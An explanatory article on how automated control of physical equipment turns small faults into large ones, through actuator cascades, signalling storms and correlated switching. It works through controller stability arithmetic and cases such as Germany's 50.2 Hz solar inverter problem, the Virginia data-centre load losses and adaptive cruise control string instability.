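# Actuator cascades and signalling storms in physical systems run by autonomous software

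## What does it mean for software to control physical equipment?

Actuator cascades and signalling storms are two ways in which automated machinery can turn a small fault into a large one. In an actuator cascade, one automatic action, such as a pump shutting itself down, sets off the next. In a signalling storm, machines send more control messages than their network can handle. Both arise in cyber-physical systems, where networked software measures and controls physical equipment. Examples include power grids, waterworks, factories, vehicle fleets and the heating of a large building. Software in these systems has opened valves and switched breakers for decades without a person approving each command. Conventional software does this by following rules and formulas that an engineer wrote, but some systems have begun to use controllers that learn their behaviour through training. Most of the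 documented incidents involved conventional software, and how far their lessons apply to trained controllers is an open question.

### The feedback loop

Software might control the depth of water in a 4 m tall tank that supplies a few streets. A sensor measures the depth, and a controller, here a small computer in a cabinet beside the tank, compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, of say 3 m. The controller then sends a command to an actuator, a device that turns commands into physical changes, which here is a motor-driven valve on the inlet pipe. The valve opens, the water rises, the sensor measures the new depth, and the cycle, called a feedback loop, repeats. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, whether or not it is a factory. Here, the plant is the tank and its water.

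The US standards institute NIST describes the same parts in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, meaning programmable systems that act on the physical world. It also describes two modes that don't use feedback. In an open loop, the commands follow settings chosen in advance. For example, the valve opens from six to seven every morning, whatever the depth. In manual mode, a person does everything. Feedback is better than a timer when nobody can predict how much water people will use, but it makes the system depend on the measurement. If the sensor sticks at 2.5 m, the controller will keep filling the tank until it overflows, even though every other part is working as designed.

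Larger installations stack control loops in layers. The regulatory layer consists of fast, simple controllers that hold setpoints. In the supervisory layer, people or slower software choose those setpoints. At the tank, the regulatory layer keeps the water at 3 m, and the supervisory layer determines whether 3 m is the right depth for tonight. The regulatory layer usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to a stored program. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software often sits above the PLC. It collects readings from scattered sites, shows them to operators in a control centre and sends new setpoints back.

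Loops in the two layers run at very different speeds, with cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. A control centre might collect readings from each site every 5 seconds or every 60 seconds. Many field devices are also programmed to act without instructions from the centre, so they can keep a tank's level steady during a network outage.

The split between supervisory and regulatory control matters because a supervisory controller can move hundreds of valves without commanding any of them directly. If it sends one wrong setpoint to every tank in a city, the regulatory controllers, all working correctly, will adjust every inlet valve to match.

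### Kinds of controller

A controller can be anything from a float on a lever to a large neural network. The useful way to order controllers is by what determines their behaviour, because that also determines how much an engineer can predict about the next command.

The simplest control software follows a threshold rule, such as opening a valve when the depth falls below 2.9 m and shutting it when the depth rises above 3.1 m. The gap keeps the valve from repeatedly opening and shutting as the depth varies around a single value. Anyone can read the rule and tell what it will do at any depth.

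Next comes the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, a standard function of PLCs. It computes the command *u* from the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measurement:

*u* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d·(d*e*/d*t*)

An engineer tunes the three constants *K*. Suppose the level is 2.8 m, so the error is 0.2 m, and *K*ₚ is 100% of valve opening per metre. The proportional term then opens the valve by 20%. If the streets draw exactly what a valve 20% open lets in, the proportional term alone would leave the level at 2.8 m for ever. The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time. With *K*ᵢ at 5% per metre-minute, ten minutes at 0.2 m below target add another 10% of opening. The derivative term responds to the speed of change. If the level is falling by 0.05 m a minute and *K*_d is 40% per metre-a-minute, it adds 2%. The formula is still short enough to analyse with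 pencil and paper, although its behaviour now depends on the recent past as well as the present reading.

Threshold rules and PID formulas usually occupy the regulatory layer, with an optimiser above them, although some machines have optimisers fast enough to drive actuators directly. The optimiser uses a model of the plant. For a tank, the model might calculate the depth in an hour as the current depth plus the hour's net inflow divided by the tank's floor area. Using forecasts of demand and the electricity price, the optimiser searches for the cheapest pumping schedule that keeps the depth between 1 m and 3.5 m over the next day. It issues the first step of that schedule, then solves the problem again with fresh readings. An engineer wrote the goal and the limits, but the optimiser calculates each command from the model and the forecasts, so a wrong forecast gives a wrong command even if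 the code has no errors.

With a reinforcement-learning policy, the engineer writes even less. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to commands. Training adjusts its internal numbers over many trials, mostly in simulation, to raise a score called the reward. The engineer picks the reward and the simulator, and learns what the policy does by testing it. The policy can sit in either layer. It may drive the joints of a walking robot, but in a building or process plant, the more cautious approach is to let it choose setpoints for PID loops underneath.

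The last kind is the language-model agent, a program that sends a description of the plant to a large language model and carries out the actions the model writes in reply, such as "set the tank level to 3.2 m". Its behaviour depends on the model's training on general text, its instructions and the rest of its input, and the same reading may produce different commands on different occasions. A reply can take seconds, which is too slow for most fast control loops. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) proposes an architecture in which generative models handle high-level reasoning and coordination. It separates fast local reflexes from slower coordination across a fleet, and both from human oversight, which is slower still. It is a position paper about how such systems should be designed, so it isn't evidence of how many exist.

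They do raise the practical difficulty that AI models, prompts and tools change within days or weeks, while the machines stay in service for years or decades. NIST gives the typical lifetime of operational technology as 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer. An operator who puts a language-model agent in charge of setpoints may therefore run many different controllers on one unchanged plant, and test results for one version may not hold for the next. Reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents are both learned controllers, and the evidence on how they behave on real equipment needs separate treatment.

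### What makes a physical failure different

Restarting an office program after it crashes is often reasonable, but NIST warns that a restart is usually not acceptable for systems that control physical processes, and that these systems cannot tolerate delay. Four properties of the equipment explain why.

Physical equipment stores energy that remains when the software stops. A 40-tonne lorry at 90 km/h carries about 12.5 megajoules of kinetic energy. A software failure does not reduce that energy, all of which has to go somewhere before the lorry is at rest. Similarly, 30 cubic metres of water in a tank weighs 30 tonnes and presses on the walls whether or not the controller is running.

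Commands also take effect after a delay. Suppose the inlet valve is at the far end of an open channel and water takes two minutes to reach the tank. After the valve closes, the water already in the channel keeps flowing into the tank for another two minutes. A controller that detects no change after opening the valve may open it further, which sends too much water into the tank two minutes later.

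Physical effects are often harder to undo than digital ones. Operators can often restore a digital system from a copy of an earlier state, but a plant has no such copy. If an overflow floods an electrical room, the room stays flooded after someone corrects the setpoint. The difference isn't absolute, since nobody can recall leaked data either, and some digital services also have tight deadlines.

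The deadline is the property that does most of the work in later arguments, and the tank gives it in one line of arithmetic. Imagine that the supervisory software sends a setpoint of 30 m where the operator meant 3.0 m, and that nothing checks the value. The regulatory controller opens the inlet valve fully. The water stands at 3 m, 1 m below the rim, and with no water leaving the tank it rises by 0.2 m a minute:

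time available = 1 m ÷ 0.2 m per minute = 5 minutes

Those five minutes have to cover detection, decision and valve travel. If the control centre collects readings every 60 seconds, the first odd value may take a full minute to arrive, and an operator who waits for a second reading to rule out a glitch loses another minute. A large valve might take 90 seconds to close, which leaves 90 seconds for a person to notice the alarm, understand it and choose the right command. Counting the full travel time is slightly cautious, because a closing valve lets in less and less water. Readings every 5 seconds would leave about 3 minutes 20 seconds. The open channel's two-minute delay would take away more time than slow readings, because the water already on its way adds 0.4 m and the valve would have to be shut after three minutes instead of five.

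Operators cannot change this deadline. It depends on the free height and the rate of rise, so a pump twice as strong would halve it. Faster software shortens only the part of the response that the software carries out. For the same reason, NIST observes that automated controllers may be necessary where people cannot reliably keep up with the process, but it also calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. These two statements become harder to reconcile as deadlines shrink.

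If the deadline is about to pass and nobody is controlling the plant, the system should enter a safe state, the condition designers specify for when reliable control is no longer possible. Whether switching equipment off is safe depends on the plant and sometimes on when it happens. Shutting the tank's inlet may be safe, but if the tank also feeds the cooling of a furnace, it is safe only for as long as the stored water lasts. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state equivalent to parking a car. Separate safety equipment can force the safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. This equipment is one of several protection layers, barriers that can each prevent an accident even if the others have failed.

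### Cascades, storms and shared causes

An actuator cascade is a sequence in which one automatic physical action creates the condition that triggers the next. For example, one pump might feed the tank and a neighbouring tank through a shared main. When the first tank reaches its upper limit, its inlet valve shuts. This raises the pressure in the main and pushes more water into the second tank, which fills sooner than usual and shuts its valve too. The pump is now working against a closed pipe, so the pressure passes its limit and the pump trips. A trip is an automatic disconnection or shutdown that protects equipment. The streets lose their supply pump even though each device followed its rule correctly.

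"Actuator cascade" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It refers to a cascading failure in which the links are automatic actions. "Cascading failure" is the established term for any case where the failure of one part brings down others, including a bridge whose hangers snap one after another with no software involved. The narrower label is useful because the remedy differs. A stronger hanger might save the bridge, but the valves and the pump above were all sound, so the rules need to change in how they interact.

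"Signalling storm" is an established term in telecommunications. Besides calls and data, a mobile network carries control signalling, the messages that authenticate a phone, open its data session or hand it from one mast to another. A signalling storm is a surge of these messages, often resent ones, that exceeds what the network or its servers can process. 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, uses the term in its description of the 5G system, where parts of the core network can subscribe to "Signalling Storm Analytics". The storms can come from users' devices or from the network's own functions.

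Resending makes a signalling storm self-reinforcing. When phones fail to open a data session, they all try again, so attempts pile up just when the servers are least able to handle them. Khan, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Comprehensive Review of Signaling Storms in 3GPP-Based Mobile Broadband Networks*, cite one operator's network on which repeats after failure made up 98.76% of all attempts to open a session, while fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded. The figure comes from an earlier source and describes a single network, so it illustrates the problem but should not be taken as typical. Pumps, chargers or vehicles that repeat unanswered messages can load a network in the same way, and the messages they lose may be commands.

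Cascades and signalling storms differ from common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, though people sometimes group them together. Suppose two level sensors have the same software bug and both freeze at midnight. Replacing one beforehand would not have saved the other, because neither failure caused the other. In the cascade, each event led to the next, so if the first tank's valve had stayed open, the second tank would not have filled early and the pump would have kept running. In a storm, the devices that resend may all be healthy, but their combined traffic overwhelms the servers. A common-cause failure can still start a cascade or a storm, for example when a bug disconnects every pump at once.

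Correlated actuation means many actuators moving the same way at nearly the same time because they share a cause. It resembles common-cause failure even more closely, but nothing has to fail. For example, a thousand working car chargers might all start at midnight to save their owners money, because a cheaper tariff begins then. If each draws 7 kilowatts, together they add 7 megawatts of demand at once.

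A NIST guide describes a hypothetical scenario in which a power grid loses the microwave link that carries its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance sets off a cascading failure across the grid, and the resulting blackout affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment. The guide advises designers to ensure that a failing component neither generates unnecessary traffic nor causes another problem elsewhere.

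A small fault can therefore grow into a large physical one in three ways. Many devices can respond to the same signal together (shared reaction), one machine's action can disturb the next (propagation), or traffic between machines can crowd out the commands they need (message overload).

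## Why can devices that each behave well destabilise a system together?

Devices that react together can leave a plant worse off than it was with fewer devices, even when every sensor reads correctly and every device follows a sensible rule. Devices that keep adjusting can together over-correct the same error, and devices that only switch on or off can all switch at the same moment. The two problems require different calculations, and spreading out the switching can make over-correction worse.

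### Too much combined correction

Suppose the water company gives its tank three extra inlet valves so that it refills faster. Each of the four valves now has its own controller, and all four controllers read the same depth sensor. Once a minute, each one lets in enough extra water to remove 30% of the error, or holds back that much if the level is too high. (The streets draw water all the time, so holding back lowers the level.) The reading arrives one minute late. A simple equation describes the result:

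*x*(*k* + 1) = *x*(*k*) − *K*·*x*(*k* − *d*)

Here *x*(*k*) is the error at step *k*, *K* is the share of the error that all the controllers together correct in one step, and *d* is the age of the reading in steps. One controller gives *K* = 0.3 and four give *K* = 1.2, with *d* = 1 in both cases. If the tank is exactly on target until a fire engine takes 10 cm of water at step 0, the error in centimetres develops like this (a negative number means that the water stands too high):

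| Step | One controller (*K* = 0.3) | Three controllers (*K* = 0.9) | Four controllers (*K* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −8.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −8.9 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −1.7 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 19.1 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 2.2 | −10.1 |

The trouble in the last column starts between steps 2 and 3. The four controllers have already added 12 cm of water, which is slightly too much, but their latest reading still shows the tank 10 cm short, so they add another 12 cm. From then on they are always responding to an out-of-date water level. The swings grow by about 9.5% a step on average. In practice the valves can only open and close so far, so the swings would stop growing once the valves were moving between fully open and fully closed.

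The limit on *K* takes a few lines to derive. If the error changes by a constant factor *z* each step, then *x*(*k*) = *z*^*k*, and putting this into the equation gives *z*^(*d*+1) − *z*^*d* + *K* = 0. The factor *z* can be a complex number, in which case the error oscillates. The error dies out only if every solution has a magnitude below 1. At the border the magnitude is exactly 1, so *z* is a pure rotation by some angle θ per step. The distance between *z* and 1 is then 2·sin(θ/2), which has to equal *K*, and matching the directions on both sides gives θ = π/(2*d* + 1). The loop is therefore stable only while

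0 < *K* < 2·sin(π/(4*d* + 2))

With *d* = 1 the limit is exactly 1, so the tank settles slowly with three controllers but oscillates with growing amplitude when a fourth is added. The same equation gives the growth rate, since its solutions for *K* = 1.2 have magnitude √1.2, or about 1.095.

The limit falls quickly as delay increases. It is 2 when the reading is fresh, 1 when it is one step old, 0.62 at two steps and 0.28 at five. A single controller that corrects 0.3 of the error is stable in the table, but it would be unstable even on its own if its readings were five minutes old.

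Testing the controllers one at a time would never reveal this problem. Each passes, because stability depends on the sum of their corrections, which isn't in any single controller's settings. Dividing the correction by the number of controllers, so that each corrects 0.075 of the error, brings the total back to 0.3 and works while all four are running. But if three drop out, the remaining one corrects the error more slowly than the original controller did, shrinking it by about 8% a step in the long run instead of about 45%.

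### Switching at the same moment

Many devices do not adjust gradually at all. A heater is on or off, and what matters to the grid is the sum. Suppose that *N* devices each have a demand that varies around its average with standard deviation σ, and that any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the total is the *N* individual variances plus a shared term ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

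variance of the total = *N*σ²·[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

If 10,000 devices each have a power draw with a standard deviation of 1 kW and are independent, their total draw has a standard deviation of 100 kW, because one heater switches on about as often as another switches off. If the correlation between any two devices is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.2 MW, 32 times as much. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a handful of homes, gives about 1 MW.

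Adding devices to a large fleet does little to smooth its total when their behaviour is correlated. With any fixed positive correlation, the fleet's swing grows almost in proportion to its size, whereas the swing of independent devices grows only with the square root of their number and so shrinks relative to the total.

The formula treats the correlation ρ as constant, which is its weakest assumption for devices with a threshold. Ten thousand inverters that all disconnect at the same frequency show no correlated switching on an ordinary day, because none of them switches. When the frequency reaches that threshold, they switch together and the correlation is close to 1. A year of measurements without such an event can therefore make the fleet look safely independent.

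Devices usually act in a correlated way for ordinary reasons. They may have identical thresholds, typically because a standard or a factory default set a single number. They may respond to the same signal, such as a cheap tariff that begins at midnight, or to their clocks reaching 6:00. Devices with the same firmware, their built-in software, can restart together after an update or hit the same bug on the same date. Devices that depend on one cloud service can all fall back to their default setting when it goes down. Copies of one trained model would also share its errors, which may be harder to find in advance than a threshold in a manual.

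### Solar inverters and 50.2 Hz

The European grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when power stations feed in more power than customers use. German rules once required solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's direct current for the grid, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was mildly useful while solar was a small part of the supply, because it removed a little of the surplus, but Germany then built a great deal more solar.

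On a sunny day, a modest surplus that pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz could now have suddenly become a very large shortage. In *Grid-related ancillary services*, the German economics ministry (BMWi) compared the capacity at stake to that of 9 to 13 large power plants, while the reserve in the whole European synchronous grid could cover a loss of 3 gigawatts. The ministry concluded that a power failure could not be ruled out. The case for acting rested on calculation, because frequencies that high were extremely rare, according to VDE FNN, the forum that writes technical rules for German grids.

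Revised rules require new generators to reduce their output gradually between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz instead of switching off abruptly. Grid operators and industry adopted these rules voluntarily for solar inverters from May 2011. Existing systems were harder to change. An ordinance of July 2012 required grid operators to adjust older inverters to switch off at different frequencies instead of all at 50.2 Hz, as the municipal utility Stadtwerke Flensburg explained in *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung* (2012).

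Staggering the thresholds works because each small disconnection reduces the surplus that is pushing the frequency up. If engineers split 9 GW of solar evenly over ten thresholds, crossing the first removes 0.9 GW, well within the 3 GW reserve, and the frequency may never reach the second. With a single threshold, all 9 GW disconnects before a smaller surplus can slow the rise.

Changing one setting in a few hundred thousand solar inverters was slow and expensive. VDE FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that the retrofit would cost €65–175 million, excluding programme management. About 90,000 mid-sized systems were due to be retrofitted by May 2014, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported delays, because the work involved network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. Since 2018, solar inverters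 across Europe have been required to reduce their output gradually or in stages when the frequency rises too high, according to Clean Energy Wire, and this has already helped to steady the frequency on some occasions.

German engineers had meanwhile turned to the opposite case, a "49.5 Hz problem" in which generators disconnect when the frequency is low. NS Energy says it became the subject of a separate study in 2012. It is worse in one respect, because every disconnection adds to the shortage, whereas at 50.2 Hz the first few disconnections help and only the excess does harm.

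### Virginia's data centres

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV transmission line in Virginia, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The January 2025 *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the grid's protection had cleared the faults properly and that utility equipment had disconnected none of the lost load. The load was all data centres, whose own equipment had switched them to backup power.

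The grid contributed through a common routine called automatic reclosing. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so after a line trips, its breakers close again in case the fault has gone. On this line, each end made three attempts, mostly at staggered times. The fault was permanent, so there were six short circuits in the area in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but they cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

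Data centres protect their servers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly when the voltage dips. The common battery type returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so a single dip has little lasting effect. Some sites instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, which typically keep supplying the load until a person switches it back to the grid. Data centre owners also told NERC about a scheme that counts dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, it transfers the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

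The third voltage dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and around 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. Disconnecting after three dips is a reasonable rule for a building, since a supply that keeps failing may be about to fail for good. Trying to reclose a line three times is also reasonable, but no one had coordinated the two rules. If the dips had come in pairs more than a minute apart, the buildings' count would have stayed at two, though a line with a passing fault might then have taken longer to return to service.

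The effect on the grid itself was small. Frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. But NERC pointed out that planners have historically prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for the sudden loss of this much demand.

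In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an opinion piece in Power Magazine, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry for copying the same reference designs from campus to campus. He argues that their protection dates from when the sector was too small to affect the grid noticeably. A transfer to battery costs the owner almost nothing, while a lost rack of servers costs a great deal, so every owner has reason to choose a sensitive setting. No individual setting is wrong, but the grid has to absorb their combined effect.

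The losses continued in 2025, when NERC counted two above 1,000 MW and many more above 100 MW, as the American Public Power Association reports. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. Level 3 is the highest of NERC's three grades and needs board approval, according to Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*. Speed was one reason for the alert. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the reductions happen in seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response.

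The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the transmission grid. These include collecting each site's backup-power settings and reconnection times, studying what happens when many sites disconnect at once, installing fault recorders, and, where possible, testing new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal while the computers are running. The companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions. Under the alert, ordinary faults should also cause no loss of computational load, but this excludes reductions that customers initiate, which accounted for all 1,500 MW lost in 2024. For those reductions, NERC asks grid companies to study the sites' settings and work with customers on staying connected "where possible".

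Before the replies were due, a similar event occurred at more than twice the size. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such event that the regional grid operator, PJM, has experienced. Demand across PJM's area fell by about 3.8% in roughly a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM considers the sites' sensitivity to voltage the likely cause, and its preliminary findings do not identify a counting scheme.

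The load disconnected in two waves, which the local utility, Dominion, put at 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW. These preliminary figures add up to more than the stated total. The first wave raised the voltage, and PJM says the second disconnected in response, so some loads were now reacting to the disconnection of others and not only to a shared disturbance. Voltage also spread the Iberian blackout of April 2025 from one generator to the next.

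Emanuel Bernabeu, the chairman of PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "They should not disconnect from the grid." Federal regulators have ordered NERC to file its first standards for these loads by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect binding national requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. Texas has its own requirements, which took effect on 1 August 2026, according to Savalia. The published findings on the Virginia events concern conventional protection logic, not trained controllers.

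### Thermostats and cheap hours

A shared signal can cause a large swing in heating demand even when every device works correctly. For example, 1,000 homes might have electric heat pumps that draw 3 kW each. On a cold night each pump runs for 20 minutes in every hour, at times that depend on the house, so total demand stays near 1 MW. If the pumps run independently, the standard deviation of that total is only about 45 kW. But if a cheap tariff begins at midnight and every smart thermostat raises its setpoint by 2 °C to store heat, all 1,000 pumps start and demand jumps to 3 MW. That 2 MW jump is about 45 standard deviations, far too large to occur by chance. An hour or two later most of the houses are warm, the pumps stop at similar times, and demand falls below its original level.

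Muratori and Rizzoni (2016), in *Residential Demand Response*, simulated households whose energy-management software schedules appliances and car charging to minimise the bill. They found that if many households used such software under a simple tariff with cheap and expensive hours, pronounced new peaks in demand could form when the cheap hours began. A tariff designed to flatten demand can therefore shift the peak and make it sharper. To address this, they proposed giving different groups of households different price schedules.

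Household demand can synchronise even without a tariff. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, Lee and Zhang (2022) found that smart thermostat schedules start warming many homes at about the same time, shortly before people get out of bed. This matters more to the grid as more homes heat with electricity. Both studies use models to estimate the load on a future grid from household behaviour, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any particular peak.

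### Spreading the response out

Staggered thresholds suit devices that react to a measurement, but they slow the response because part of the fleet waits for the disturbance to get worse before acting. A slope like the German one avoids this wait, but it turns the switches into controllers, so the limit on *K* applies again. If the slope is steep and the measurement slow, the inverters can overshoot together as the four valves did.

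When devices respond to a clock or a price, a random delay is simpler. Great Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require private charge points to wait a random time before they start, stop or change their load. The default maximum is ten minutes, and the charge point must allow a remote increase to thirty. If a thousand 7 kW chargers respond to the same midnight tariff, the default delay spreads the 7 MW increase over ten minutes, or about 0.7 MW a minute, which power stations can follow. The final load is still 7 MW, so a local cable that can't carry that much will overload within those ten minutes.

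The average charger waits five minutes, which hardly matters to a car that stays parked until morning. The same delay would be far too long for a data centre whose servers need power within milliseconds, or a battery that has to steady the frequency within seconds. Random delay also fails if chargers with identical firmware generate their random numbers from the same starting value, because they will all wait for, say, 417 seconds and then switch on together. Programmers also use random waiting to space out resent messages, and the starting values need to differ there too.

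Delay does more harm inside a feedback loop, because a controller that waits before acting uses an older reading. If the reading's age rises from one step to three, the limit on *K* falls from 1 to 0.45. A delay that would protect the grid from a thousand chargers could therefore push the four tank controllers further into oscillation.

A dead band is a range of error in which a controller does nothing. With a dead band of 2 cm, the tank's valves would ignore ripples on the surface and stop reacting to each other's small corrections. However, they would also start correcting later, and the level could stay up to 2 cm off target indefinitely. A dead band doesn't help with large errors, and if every device has the same one, its edge is another threshold they all share.

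Ramp limits cap how fast a device may change its output or demand, and they matter most when equipment reconnects. NERC's review of the 2024 event recommended that agreements with large customers include ramp rates for reconnection, because a gigawatt of demand returning at once is itself a disturbance. At 60 MW a minute, the 1,260 MW would take 21 minutes to return, and some sites would still be burning diesel during that time. Ramp limits also add delay to a feedback loop, so an engineer who adds one to a fast controller has to recheck its stability.

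### If someone does it on purpose

An attacker could in principle exploit anything that synchronises devices by accident. Someone who controlled enough large household appliances through the internet could switch them together, though researchers disagree about how much damage this would do. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated sudden changes in demand on models of real grids and found that some could cause cascading line failures and large blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, using a model of a large North American grid that included more detail about its protection systems. In their simulations, such attacks could force the grid to disconnect some customers or split into parts, but did not black out the whole system.

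The results depend mainly on how fully each simulation represents the automatic protection that real grids already have. For example, grids can disconnect selected customers when the frequency drops, to keep power on for the rest. A model that omits this mechanism will show a collapse where the real grid would have a serious but limited outage. But assuming the mechanism always works will make a model underestimate the risk, because protection settings can themselves be badly coordinated, as they were in Virginia.

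The July 2026 event was an accidental and fairly large test, and its outcome supports the more reassuring simulations. PJM lost 3.8% of its demand almost at once and brought its power imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. But PJM belongs to one of the largest interconnected grids in the world, and a sudden drop in demand leaves operators with plenty of generation to turn down. A sudden rise in demand on a small island grid, on a day when every generator is already running near capacity, would be a much more severe test.

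## How does a disturbance grow as it passes from one machine to the next?

In the July 2026 event in Virginia, some data centres disconnected because others had just raised the voltage by disconnecting. When machines disturb one another like this, the outcome depends on how much of the disturbance each one passes on. This is easiest to measure in a line of cars, where each car follows only one other.

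### A line of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap to the car in front and accelerates or brakes to maintain it. Suppose the leader of a long line of cars using ACC briefly slows by 3 km/h. If each car's dip in speed is 10% larger than that of the car ahead, the twentieth follower slows by 3 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 20 km/h. If each dip is 10% smaller, the twentieth follower slows by less than 0.4 km/h. Engineers call a line "string stable" if a speed change does not grow as it passes back from car to car. A line can be string unstable even if each car, on its own, returns smoothly to the right gap.

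A disturbance grows when a follower brakes late and loses part of its gap, because it then has to drive slower than the car in front for a while to regain the distance. Setting the gap in seconds instead of metres helps, because the required distance shrinks as traffic slows.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. The makers' code was closed to them, so they fitted a formula to each car's behaviour:

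acceleration = *k*₁·(gap − *g* − *T*·*v*) + *k*₂·(*w* − *v*)

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *w* the speed of the car in front, *g* the gap at a standstill and *T* the time gap in seconds. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If the speed in front oscillates at frequency ω, the follower's oscillation is larger or smaller by a factor whose square is

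(*k*₁² + *k*₂²ω²) ÷ [(*k*₁ − ω²)² + (*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)²ω²]

This stays at or below 1 for every frequency only if *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2. The condition ignores sensor delay, which the fitted model includes and makes stability harder to reach. One of the sedans had *k*₁ = 0.052, *k*₂ = 0.338 and *T* = 0.82 seconds at its closest following setting, so the left side is about 0.59. With the same two constants, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, and fewer cars would fit on the road.

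All seven models were string unstable at both their closest and their widest following settings. The team then put seven of those sedans in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph and slowed the leader by 6 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last one slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC and returned control to the driver. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per car. If that growth had continued, the eleventh follower would have stopped.

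The fitted formula had predicted a dip of 21 mph, so it may understate the problem. But only one car model was driven in a real line, and Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also create traffic waves and may be worse. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a line of 2015 luxury electric cars could damp some disturbances even though the system was string unstable.

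### Using a few cars to calm the rest

A car that passes on a smaller disturbance than it receives can absorb waves that human drivers amplify. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 22 cars on a circular track and controlled the speed of only one. A wave formed while people drove all the cars, and the controlled car then damped it. The researchers tracked every car by video and recorded its fuel consumption, so they could compare the same drivers before and after the control began.

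The CIRCLES project tested the idea for five days in November 2022, with 100 specially equipped cars driving in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Their controllers, some of them learned, handled speed but not steering. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of reinforcement-learning policy. One commanded the car's acceleration directly, while the other chose settings for the car's existing ACC. A central server suggested target speeds, using traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. This data was too coarse for braking decisions, so each car had to make its own.

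In the simulation that tested the policies, 24 human-driven cars followed each automated one. If each human driver enlarges a dip by 2%, the 24 together enlarge it by 61%, so the automated car has to pass on less than 62% of the dip it receives to keep it from growing overall. If each driver enlarges it by 10%, that limit falls to about 10%.

Jang and colleagues present results from both simulation and the road, and they credit the learned controller with smoothing the flow. The motorway test established that learned controllers can manage speed in 100 cars in live traffic. It is weaker evidence than the ring that they smooth the traffic around them, because nobody can rerun the same morning's traffic without the 100 cars. The energy results in such work also rely on calculation. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes checking energy models against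 vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, an indoor rolling road for measuring cars.

### When one trip causes several

A car in a line has one car directly behind it, but a power station that trips can push several others past their limits. Suppose each trip causes λ further trips on average. The first causes λ, those cause λ² between them, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

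1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

This gives two trips when λ is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and twenty when it is 0.95.

Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of further trips each trip causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, then at λ = 0.9 about 41% of cascades end with the first trip and more than half end with at most two. The average is still ten because a few are very large. An operator of such a grid could see only small events for years and conclude that it is robust. Above λ = 1, the expected number of trips grows with every round until the system runs out of machines or something intervenes. Even at λ = 1.5, about 42% of cascades would die out by themselves.

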